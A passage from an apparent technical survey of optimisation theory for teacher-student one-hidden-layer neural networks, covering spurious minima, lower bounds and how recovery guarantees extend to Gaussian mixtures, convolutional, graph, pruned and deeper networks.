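The closed-form Hessian shows where the length condition comes from. The sum of the eigenvalues of Sᵢ is a positive multiple of

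Σ_{j≠i} ‖wⱼ‖ sin θᵢⱼ − Σⱼ sin θᵢⱼ⋆,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between student neurons i and j, and θᵢⱼ⋆ is the angle between student neuron i and teacher neuron j. Let i be the longest student neuron. It accounts for at least a fraction 1/k of the total length, so the other neurons' lengths add up to at most k − 1, and so does the first sum. The second sum is at least k − 1, because sin θ ≥ 1 − cos² θ and the squared cosines with k perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The difference is therefore zero or negative. It can be zero for every choice of longest neuron only if the student's neurons equal the teacher's up to order and sign, and such a student is never at a spurious minimum.

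In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98, just below the limit, and the difference is negative for all six neurons. Splitting any of them therefore gives a saddle point.

Safran and colleagues could not prove that every minimum satisfies the length condition. Their Proposition 1 only bounds the total length by km, or k² at matched width. They tested the condition for every matched width from 6 to 100, with 500 ordinary random starts per width and another 100 from weights with a total length of about 2k². Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, usually with a total length slightly below k. At every spurious minimum they found, each matrix Sᵢ had a negative eigenvalue.

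### Minima that survive the extra neuron

The splitting theorems cover only copies of minima from narrower networks, but wider networks can also have spurious minima of their own. Safran and Shamir found one for a teacher with eight neurons and a student with nine. Seven student neurons are close to teacher neurons. The other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, in different directions. Two halves of a split neuron would be parallel, so this minimum is not a split copy.

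Huang and colleagues linked the loss at these minima to the number of student neurons that are anti-aligned with teacher neurons. Because the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products of student neurons with one another and with teacher neurons, its stationary points satisfy equations that don't involve the input dimension. To solve these equations, they assumed that the student neurons form two groups, aligned and anti-aligned with teacher neurons, and that all neurons within a group play equivalent roles. Each number of anti-aligned neurons then gives a different loss level, and the predicted levels match those at which simulated training stops.

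With 17 teacher neurons and a student of the same size, 28% of runs ended with one anti-aligned neuron, 29% with two and 19% with three. Adding one student neuron reduced these shares to 0%, 2% and 11%. The share with four anti-aligned neurons rose slightly, from 8% to 9%. An extra neuron thus removes the simplest spurious minima but leaves more complicated ones.

The next table compares how often runs reached a global minimum for this teacher. The last row comes from a comparison of optimisers in the same paper.

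| | Matched width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Shamir | 10% | 77% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, by type of minimum | 13% | 59% | 99.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, by optimiser | 13% | 64% | 78% |

One extra neuron helps a lot in all three rows. The effect of a second extra neuron differs between rows, although training both layers in the optimiser comparison also gave 99.5%. In the middle row, a few of the 10,000 runs still ended with two or three anti-aligned neurons, which suggests that two extra neurons make spurious minima rare but don't eliminate them.

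### Some teachers are harder than others

These experiments use perpendicular teacher neurons. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, varied the teacher instead. Their networks have biases, and the students train both layers on a finite dataset. They compared three types of teacher:

- **Maximally dissimilar.** The weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half of the output weights are +1 and half −1.
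- **Standard.** The weight vectors are random, the biases are zero and the output signs are random.
- **Minimally dissimilar.** The weight vectors all lie in a narrow cone, the output weights are all +1 and the biases differ.

In almost all settings, students matched the maximally dissimilar teachers most often and the minimally dissimilar ones least often. They succeeded less often with more teacher neurons and more often with more input dimensions. The ranking of teachers was similar for softplus and tanh. This ranking also agrees with the local theory, in which nearly parallel teacher neurons make the loss almost flat. However, the local theorems don't cover most of these teachers, because they have biases or more neurons than input dimensions.

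The difference depends on both the directions and the signs. Giving dissimilar teachers equal signs, or similar teachers mixed signs, led to success rates only slightly above those for the minimally dissimilar type. With equal signs, student neurons often moved "out of bounds", meaning that the point where the ReLU switches on lay beyond all the training data, so the neuron was either always off or purely linear on the data. With mixed signs, students more often settled at spurious minima where every neuron still switched on and off within the data.

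Many neurons went out of bounds because their output weights started with the wrong sign and their biases moved them away from the data before those weights could change sign. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore trained the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly. This substantially raised success rates for all three types of teacher, whereas switching from gradient flow to the Adam optimiser did not.

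### Convolutional networks with one filter

Proofs that follow gradient descent all the way from a random start exist for a few simpler teachers, including Xu and Du's proof for a single ReLU neuron. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies a convolutional network, which applies one weight vector w, called a filter, to several separate patches of the input. The output is Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, w·zⱼ), where zⱼ is the j-th patch. Gradient descent trains both the filter and the output weights a on the population loss, with a parameterisation that fixes the filter's length.

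This loss also has a spurious minimum, at which the filter points in the opposite direction to the teacher's filter w⋆. Gradient descent turns the filter w towards w⋆ when a·a⋆ is positive and away from it when a·a⋆ is negative. It recovers the teacher if a·a⋆ starts positive, w starts within 90 degrees of w⋆, and the initial output weights have a small enough sum. All three conditions then persist during training. For a random pair (w, a) with small output weights, at least one of the four sign choices (±w, ±a) meets these conditions, so a user can try all four. When the teacher's output weights nearly sum to zero, another of the four choices leads to the spurious minimum with high probability.

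Training is slow at first because a random filter is almost perpendicular to w⋆. If θ is the angle between them, each step multiplies sin² θ by a factor of at most 1 − ηλₜ cos θ, where λₜ is proportional to a·a⋆. Both cos θ and a·a⋆ start small, and convergence is linear once they have grown.

Du and colleagues also ran gradient descent from 5,000 random starts per setting and measured how often it succeeded. The success rate was 50% when the teacher's output weights summed to zero. When the square of their sum was nine times the sum of their squares, the rate was 100% with 25 patches but 63% with 100 patches. A large sum helps because it can push the student's output weights towards the correct sign before the filter turns too far in the wrong direction.

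### Linear teachers

Two ReLU neurons can represent a linear function, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) train a student with two ReLU neurons to match a linear teacher b·x. At the solution, the neurons point along b and −b, so they are never active on the same input. If the output weights are fixed at 1 and −1, the population Hessian at this solution is ½I, which has the best possible conditioning.

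Far from the solution, the loss has points where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature, so the usual arguments that gradient descent escapes saddle points don't apply. This happens whenever the effective weight vectors (each output weight's size times its hidden weight vector) are (c + 1)b and cb with c > 0. The student then computes max(0, b·x) instead of b·x.

Tinaz and colleagues prove that a small random start avoids these points. The hidden weights first align with ±b, then both layers grow, and finally the effective weights converge linearly to the teacher. The proof needs only a constant times d samples, which gradient descent reuses at every step. Its bound on the gradient's sampling error tightens as the weights approach the solution. This kind of bound, which Zhang and colleagues' analysis lacks, allows exact recovery.

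The theorem assumes that one output weight starts positive and the other negative. If the signs are random, the two weights have the same sign half of the time, and in the experiments the runs that started this way got stuck.

With four or more neurons, a linear teacher has infinitely many exact representations, including some in which no neuron points along the teacher's direction. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent still aligns every neuron along that direction if it starts from small enough weights. The algorithm updates both layers on one randomly chosen example at a time from a fixed dataset.

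The proof relies on an identity that holds for any non-zero weight vector w and a teacher direction θ⋆ of length one:

E[(θ⋆·x) 1{w·x > 0} x] = ½θ⋆.

Here 1{w·x > 0} is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The inputs x and −x are equally likely, exactly one of them activates the neuron, and (θ⋆·x)x is the same for both. While the student's output is negligible, the teacher therefore pulls each neuron towards θ⋆ or −θ⋆, depending on the sign of its output weight, regardless of the neuron's current direction.

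Let A be the size of a neuron's output weight and B the component of its hidden weights in the direction of the pull. On average, one step changes them to approximately

A + (τ/2)B and B + (τ/2)A,

where τ is proportional to the step size. Their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks, while the part of the hidden weights perpendicular to θ⋆ barely changes. The neuron therefore turns towards ±θ⋆ before the student's output becomes large. In the second phase the neurons grow until they fit the teacher, and the proof shows that interactions between them don't undo the alignment.

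By the theorem, gradient descent reaches a prediction error of order ε using on the order of d/ε² samples and d²/ε³ steps, up to logarithmic factors. All neurons are then within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of the teacher's line. In a run with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, the largest angle stayed below 0.05 radians from step 4,340 on, and the loss fell below one millionth at step 6,440.

The small initialisation is probably essential. In a four-neuron run by Tinaz and colleagues, no single neuron aligned with the teacher, although the sums of neurons with the same output sign did. The guarantee of Tsikouras and colleagues also covers only a finite time, and it doesn't determine how fast the run would converge afterwards. Near an aligned solution, the loss can grow as slowly as the cube of the distance from it, as in other ReLU networks with extra neurons.

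### A proof that ends with local strong convexity

Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, use local strong convexity for the last part of training. Their teacher has two hidden stages, and its input has d patches of d numbers each. The first stage applies the same weight vector β⋆ and activation to every patch, and the second applies another weight vector θ⋆ and an activation to the d results. The student has the same form, and its two vectors are trained together with a new sample at every step.

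Random unit vectors start with overlaps β·β⋆ and θ·θ⋆ of order 1/√d. Each overlap speeds up the growth of the other, and both exceed a positive constant after order d log² d samples. Another order d samples bring the weights into a neighbourhood of the teacher where the loss is strongly convex. This phase is short because the neighbourhood's size doesn't shrink as d grows. Within the neighbourhood, order d log(1/ε) further samples bring both overlaps to at least 1 − ε.

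The theorem assumes that no single coordinate of the teacher's vectors dominates and that the activation has a non-zero average slope under Gaussian inputs. If the average slope is zero, the initial pull towards the teacher is too weak, and training failed in Dai and Bruna's simulations.

These proofs all concern teachers for which each student weight vector has to align with essentially one line. When the teacher has several different ReLU neurons, gradient descent from a small initialisation first turns many student neurons towards a similar average direction. The student neurons must then separate and align with different teacher neurons. At the spurious minima of Safran and Shamir, they have not separated in a way that matches all the teacher neurons.

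### Limits on any efficient method

For some teachers, neither a better start nor extra neurons can make gradient descent efficient. The proofs use correlational statistical queries, in which the learner chooses a function q and receives the average E[y q(x)] to within a tolerance τ. Such queries are enough to estimate the gradient of the squared loss, because its only unknown part is the average of the label times the derivatives of the student's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this makes them the natural model for squared-loss training.

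Suppose N possible teachers are mutually uncorrelated, and q and the teachers' outputs have mean square 1. The squared correlations of q with the N teachers add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² teachers have a correlation with q larger than τ. For the others, zero is a valid answer to the query. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² teachers, and finding the right one takes about Nτ² queries.

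A small ReLU network already shows how to build such a family. Four neurons can compute

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|,

with weight vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and output weight +1, and weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and output weight −1. Changing the sign of x₁ or x₂ changes the sign of the output, so the networks built from two different pairs of inputs are uncorrelated. The same construction works for any even number s of inputs. It uses one neuron for each of the 2ˢ patterns of signs, and the output weight is the product of the signs. With 1,000 inputs and s = 6, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ such teachers with 64 neurons each. At a tolerance of 0.001, identifying one takes over a billion queries. The moments that tensor initialisation uses are all zero for these teachers, because every moment of order below six vanishes.

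*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that the computation needed to learn these networks from Gaussian inputs can grow faster than any polynomial. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger lower bound of d^(Ω(k)) for k ReLU neurons with output weights of either sign.

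These bounds do not apply to well-conditioned teachers. The 64 weight vectors in the example lie in a six-dimensional space, so they are linearly dependent and the condition number κ is infinite. When the vectors are independent and κ is moderate, the tensor method estimates them from a number of samples polynomial in d, k and κ, so no superpolynomial lower bound can hold for those teachers. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds* cites this result of Zhong and colleagues and concludes that assumptions of this type are necessary. Safran and Shamir's perpendicular teachers have κ = 1, so the spurious minima there obstruct gradient descent at matched width but do not show that the learning problem is hard.

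The hard families also depend on cancellation between positive and negative output weights. When all output weights are positive, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for up to about √(log d) neurons. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for output weights of either sign when the number of neurons, k, is fixed. This is compatible with the lower bound, because d^(Ω(k)) is polynomial in d for fixed k.

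For noiseless labels, these lower bounds apply only to correlational queries, as Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) note in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. A method that uses other statistics of the labels, such as averages of a non-linear function of y, might avoid them. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for general statistical queries, but for networks with two hidden layers. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) gives a hardness result for one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs that applies to all polynomial-time algorithms, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

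## Do the guarantees survive other inputs, noise and architectures?

The local guarantees extend to Gaussian mixtures and to convolutional, graph and pruned networks, though they often require more samples. They weaken when no network of the student's size fits the labels, and few cover networks with more than one hidden layer.

The proof uses each assumption in a different step. Gaussian inputs make it possible to calculate the curvature and the moments used to find the starting point. Because the teacher has the same form as the student, the residual is zero at W⋆. With only one hidden layer, the inputs to the hidden neurons don't change during training.

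Treating the output weights as known removes a scaling symmetry. Doubling a ReLU neuron's hidden weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged, so training both layers would create k flat directions in the loss even at matched width.

### Gaussian inputs with another covariance or mean

If the inputs have mean zero and a known covariance Σ, then x = Σ^(1/2)z for a standard Gaussian z, and w·x = (Σ^(1/2)w)·z. This is the standard Gaussian problem with teacher weights Σ^(1/2)W⋆, so all the theorems apply. But rescaling can worsen the teacher's conditioning. For example, if two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and each of two ReLU teacher neurons depends on a different input, rescaling reduces the angle between the weight vectors from 90 to about 26 degrees and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue from 0.091 to 0.0024.

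A non-zero mean μ is harder to remove. Subtracting it from the inputs gives each neuron a bias w·μ, and the theorems so far assume neurons without biases.

### Gaussian mixtures

In *Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data*, Li, Zhang and Wang (2022) draw each input from a mixture of several Gaussians. Component l has weight p_l, mean μ_l and identity covariance. The setting is otherwise the classification problem of Fu and colleagues, with k sigmoid neurons, random labels of 0 or 1 and the cross-entropy loss.

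Their theorem requires

n ≥ poly(k, κ) · B · d log² d,

where B depends on the mixture. From a tensor start, gradient descent on one reused training set then satisfies

‖W_T − Ŵ‖_F ≤ (1 − q/k²)^T ‖W₀ − Ŵ‖_F,

where q also depends on the mixture. The limit Ŵ is within order k^(5/2)√(d log n/n) of the teacher, up to the order of the neurons. Moving any coordinate of a group's mean away from zero increases B and decreases q, so training needs more samples and more steps.

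*How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows each group its own covariance Σ_l. Its bounds change when one group's parameters vary.

| Change in group l | Factor in the sample bound | Convergence factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves away from zero | ‖μ_l‖⁴ up to length 1, then ‖μ_l‖¹² | 1 − order 1/(1 + ‖μ_l‖²) |
| Covariance grows | ‖Σ_l‖³ | 1 − order 1/(1 + ‖Σ_l‖) |
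| Covariance shrinks towards zero | ‖Σ_l‖⁻³ | 1 − order ‖Σ_l‖³ |

Doubling a long mean vector can thus multiply the sample bound by 4,096. Large inputs are a problem because they push the sigmoid into its flat regions. If a group has almost no variance, its inputs are nearly identical and carry little information about most weight directions.

The last row is probably too pessimistic when only one group shrinks. The population Hessian is the average of the groups' Hessians, weighted by their fractions, and none of these has a negative eigenvalue at the teacher's weights. A shrinking group therefore can't cancel the other groups' curvature, so the true sample requirement should level off. The theorem also assumes that the ratio τ of the groups' largest to smallest standard deviation is bounded, which fails if one group shrinks alone. The curvature bound contains a factor of τ⁻ᵏ, and the sample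 bound contains a factor of τ²ᵏ, which is about a million for ten neurons and τ = 2.

Both papers compute the starting point from moments, which must be redefined for a mixture because the Hermite corrections no longer apply. Li, Zhang and Wang multiply the label by derivatives of the mixture density p, each divided by p. These are the score functions of Janzamin and colleagues, and computing them requires knowing or estimating the mixture's parameters first. The printed algorithm finds the teacher's subspace from the second-order moment, a weighted sum of the matrices wᵢ⋆wᵢ⋆ᵀ with coefficients proportional to E[φ″(wᵢ⋆·x)]. For the sigmoid, φ″ is odd, so this moment vanishes whenever the mixture is symmetric about zero. A contracted third-order moment would then have to replace it, as for standard Gaussian inputs.

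The 2022 simulations used such symmetric mixtures in two of the three experiments, but started from random weights. With three neurons and input dimension d from 12 to 50, the sample size at which 20 runs reached the same endpoint grew almost linearly with d. This criterion does not measure distance from the teacher. In the 2024 simulations, which started near the teacher, convergence was fastest when the covariance had norm 1.

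Li and colleagues also tested two groups that both had mean zero, with the minority's covariance ten times the majority's. Raising the minority's share from 0 to 30% increased the minority's own test loss. When the covariances were swapped, a larger minority share reduced that loss. Their theorem gives a bound on this test loss that tends to zero as n grows. But even the teacher has a positive cross-entropy, because the labels are random given the input, so the bound can hold only for the excess over the teacher's loss.

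### Symmetric inputs

Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, don't need to know the input density. They assume only that x and −x are equally likely, along with conditions that exclude degenerate cases. For one ReLU neuron this gives

E[yx] = ½ E[xxᵀ] w,

because averaging max(0, w·x)x over x and −x gives ½(w·x)x. Two averages over the data and a matrix inverse therefore recover w.

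For several neurons, the method requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. The label is then a vector, y = A max(0, Wx) plus noise, and some weighted sums u·y of the outputs contain only a single neuron. To find them, Ge and colleagues use an identity that every single neuron ŷ satisfies without noise:

E[ŷ²] = 2 E[ŷx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[ŷx].

If ŷ instead combines several neurons with coefficients cᵢ, the left side minus the right side is

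Σ_{i<j} cᵢcⱼ E[|wᵢ·x| |wⱼ·x| 1{wᵢ·x and wⱼ·x have opposite signs}].

The terms of this sum can cancel to zero when the coefficients have different signs, so one equation isn't enough. Ge and colleagues also weight the terms by products of two input coordinates. They require the resulting vectors, one for each pair of neurons, to be linearly independent. Their algorithm then recovers the network in polynomial time from polynomially many samples. But it doesn't use gradient descent, and the theorem doesn't cover networks with a single output and several neurons.

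*When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?* (2017) proves that, for a simpler network with one convolutional filter, gradient descent from a random start recovers the filter on non-Gaussian inputs if the patches within each input have similar directions.

### Convolutional networks

Fu and colleagues also analyse a convolutional network that averages the sigmoid outputs of one filter w over k non-overlapping patches. Moving the filter by u changes the output by the average of φ′(w·xⱼ)(u·xⱼ) over the patches xⱼ. The patches are independent and each term has mean zero, so the terms can't systematically cancel as they can for separate neurons. The curvature is at least of order ρ_CNN/k, with

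ρ_CNN = min{E[φ′(z)²z²], E[φ′(z)²]},

where z is normal with standard deviation ‖w⋆‖. The condition numbers κ and λ disappear because there is only one weight vector. For a filter of length one, ρ_CNN is about 0.024, or 11 times the value of ρ for fully connected sigmoid neurons.

The sample bound, of order dk⁵ log² d/ρ_CNN², is still linear in d, although the filter has only d/k weights. In the experiments, gradient descent started at a distance from the teacher of up to 90% of the filter's norm, compared with 10% for the fully connected network.

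With several filters, the problem of separating them returns. Zhong, Song and Dhillon (2017), in *Learning Non-overlapping Convolutional Neural Networks with Multiple Kernels*, apply k filters to each of s patches and add up all the outputs. They require k ≤ d/s and bound the Hessian's eigenvalues near the teacher between orders

sρ(σₖ)/(κ²λ) and ks²σ₁²ᵖ.

The guaranteed number of gradient descent steps therefore grows linearly with the number of patches. The upper bound contains s² because, for activations such as the ReLU, φ′(w·x)x has a non-zero mean that adds up across patches. The lower bound relies only on random variation, which contributes s.

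Their tensor initialisation correlates the label with one patch at a time. The other patches are independent of that patch, so they contribute nothing to the average. Overlapping patches share inputs, which invalidates this argument and the curvature calculation. The other restrictions of the fully connected theorem still apply, including fresh samples for every step and smooth activations for gradient descent.

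### Graph networks

In a graph network, a node's label depends on its neighbours' inputs as well as its own. *Fast Learning of Graph Neural Networks with Guaranteed Generalizability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives every node an independent Gaussian input vector. Each hidden neuron receives a weighted sum of a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors. This sum is also Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so most of the curvature proof still applies.

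The training samples are no longer independent, however. Two nodes share inputs if they are neighbours or have a common neighbour. If no node has more than δ neighbours, each node shares inputs with at most δ² others. This explains the factor 1 + δ² in the sample bound for ReLU regression, which is of order

(1 + δ²) κ⁹λ²k⁸ d log N log(1/ε),

where N is the number of nodes. At four neighbours per node the factor is 17.

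The printed bound also contains the fourth power of the largest singular value of the normalised adjacency matrix. Zhang and colleagues link this singular value to the average number of neighbours, but with their normalisation it is exactly 1 for every undirected graph. The bound therefore misses an effect seen in their experiments, which needed more samples when the average rose and the maximum stayed fixed. Cycles, grids and random graphs with about four neighbours per node needed almost the same number of samples.

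The theorem gives exact linear convergence for ReLU neurons, which Zhong and colleagues proved only for smooth activations. Using fresh batches avoids the need to integrate the empirical Hessian across kinks. When the weights are chosen before the batch is drawn, the sampling error in the noiseless gradient shrinks as the weights approach the teacher, because every term in that gradient is proportional to the residual. The contraction then comes from the population gradient, which has no kinks near the teacher.

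The algorithm also adds momentum, a multiple of the previous step. For five perpendicular neurons of equal length, the bound on the steps needed to shrink the error by a factor of e falls from about 440 to 21.

The tensor initialisation, as printed, has two problems. It takes the neurons' directions from the third-order moment, which is zero for ReLU neurons when the Hermite corrections are correct. The corrections also assume that the hidden neurons' inputs have variance 1 per coordinate, but on a graph with δ neighbours per node the variance is 1/(δ + 1). Using fourth-order moments with the correct variance should fix both problems. The experiments avoided them by starting within 50% of the teacher's weights.

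### Pruned networks

Pruning removes connections from a network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, study a ReLU teacher in which each neuron reads only some of the inputs. The student trains on a fixed set of connections, called a mask, that must include all the teacher's connections. The required sample size is then of order

k⁶ r̃ log(1/ε),

up to another logarithm and conditioning factors. The quantity r̃ is at most the average number of connections per student neuron, and at least an eighth of it. Keeping 20 of 100 inputs per neuron therefore reduces the bound at least fivefold.

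Zhang and colleagues also report that pruning enlarges the region of strong convexity. At a fixed sample size, having fewer weights reduces the sampling error in the Hessian, so the curvature can change more with distance before strong convexity fails. The difference in their bound disappears as the sample size n grows.

The theorem doesn't cover masks that miss some of the teacher's connections. In simulations with 100 inputs, five neurons and masks that contained 85–90% of the teacher's connections, the test error still fell linearly at first, and heavier pruning still reduced the number of samples needed. When the teacher used 20% of the connections and the pruning algorithm removed more than 80%, the test error became large at every sample size.

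### Labels that no teacher fits exactly

Independent noise with mean zero leaves the minimum of the population loss at the teacher, but a systematic error moves it. Zhang and colleagues allow "arbitrary unknown additive noise" of bounded size and give an error floor that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. This can't hold for a constant error, so the theorem also needs the noise to average to zero. Suppose a single ReLU teacher neuron has length one and every label is too high by c. The best student neuron in the same direction then has length 1 + 0.80c, however many samples there are.

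Strong convexity can still limit the damage. Let the labels be the teacher's outputs plus a fixed function e(x) with root mean square ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the population gradient at W⋆ is at most ε√M₀, where M₀ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue there without the error. If the loss with the error still has curvature of at least m₀ in a neighbourhood of W⋆, and ε√M₀/m₀ is smaller than its radius, the neighbourhood contains a minimum within

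‖Ŵ − W⋆‖_F ≤ ε√M₀/m₀.

Gradient descent on the population loss converges linearly to Ŵ if it starts close enough to Ŵ. For five perpendicular squared ReLU neurons of length one, the curvature at the teacher gives a distance of about 9ε. This argument fails if the misfit is large, because the residual can make the Hessian negative in some directions.

### Students that are too narrow

A student with fewer neurons than the teacher (m < k) has a large misfit because it is too small to match the teacher. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The teacher's k weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and its output weights are 1. The activation is the error function, and training adjusts both of the student's layers.

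The loss provably has critical points at which some student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the others each approximate the sum of a group of teacher neurons. For an odd activation, neurons with perpendicular weights have uncorrelated outputs, so fitting each group is a separate problem. Among these critical points, the loss is lowest when m − 1 of the m student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last averages all the remaining teacher neurons.

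The activation erf(z/√2) gives a simple formula. The best single neuron for a group of ℓ teacher neurons has output weight ℓ and length 1/√(2ℓ − 1), which leaves a mean squared error of

ℓ/3 − (2/π)ℓ² arcsin(1/(2ℓ)).

With four teacher neurons and two student neurons, the error is 0.041 if one student neuron copies a teacher neuron and the other averages the remaining three, and 0.046 if each averages a pair. A student neuron that averages five teacher neurons leaves only about 4% of their variance unexplained, so a low loss doesn't mean the student has found the individual teacher neurons.

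In simulations, gradient flow always reached the best critical point of this kind when the relative width m/k was below about 0.46. Above about 0.6, it always ended with each student neuron approximately copying a different teacher neuron. Between these values, both outcomes occurred. ReLU students ended near similar configurations but not exactly at them, because ReLU outputs have non-zero means and the groups interact. These results show where training ends, but local linear convergence to those points would also require the Hessian to be positive definite, except along directions that leave the function unchanged.

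### Deeper networks

At zero training error, the Hessian of a deep network for the squared loss is still an average of squares, but its smallest eigenvalue is hard to bound. *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?* lists three obstacles: the Hessian is more complicated, the inputs to later layers depend on the earlier weights, and the initialisation needs a new method. The outputs of a ReLU layer aren't Gaussian even if the network's inputs are, so the explicit calculations work only for the first layer. Training all the layers also brings back the flat directions that come from rescaling ReLU neurons.

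Dai and Bruna prove local strong convexity for networks with two hidden stages, each with only one weight vector. The PL* theory of Liu, Zhu and Belkin applies to networks of any depth, but it doesn't guarantee recovery of the teacher.

| Assumption | What relaxes it | What is lost | Outside these theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian inputs | Rescaling for a known covariance; mixtures (Li, Zhang and Wang; Li and colleagues); symmetric inputs (Ge and colleagues) | Conditioning worsens; sample bounds grow with the means and variances; symmetric inputs need a moment method and several outputs | General inputs for a single-output network with several neurons |
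| Fully connected, independent samples | Separate patches (Fu and colleagues; Zhong, Song and Dhillon); graphs and known masks (two papers by Zhang and colleagues) | More steps as patches are added; a factor 1 + δ² in samples for graphs; the mask must be accurate | Several filters on overlapping patches; masks that miss teacher connections |
| Labels from a matching teacher | Mean-zero noise; small systematic errors; narrow students (Şimşek and colleagues) | Exact recovery | Linear convergence under a large misfit |
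| Known output weights | Tensor recovery of signs for homogeneous activations (Zhong and colleagues) | With smooth gradient descent, only squared-ReLU-type activations remain | Tensor recovery of unknown output weights for sigmoid neurons |
| One hidden layer | One weight vector per stage (Dai and Bruna); very wide networks (Liu, Zhu and Belkin) | Several different neurons per layer, or recovery of the teacher | Recovery of deep teachers with several different neurons in each layer |
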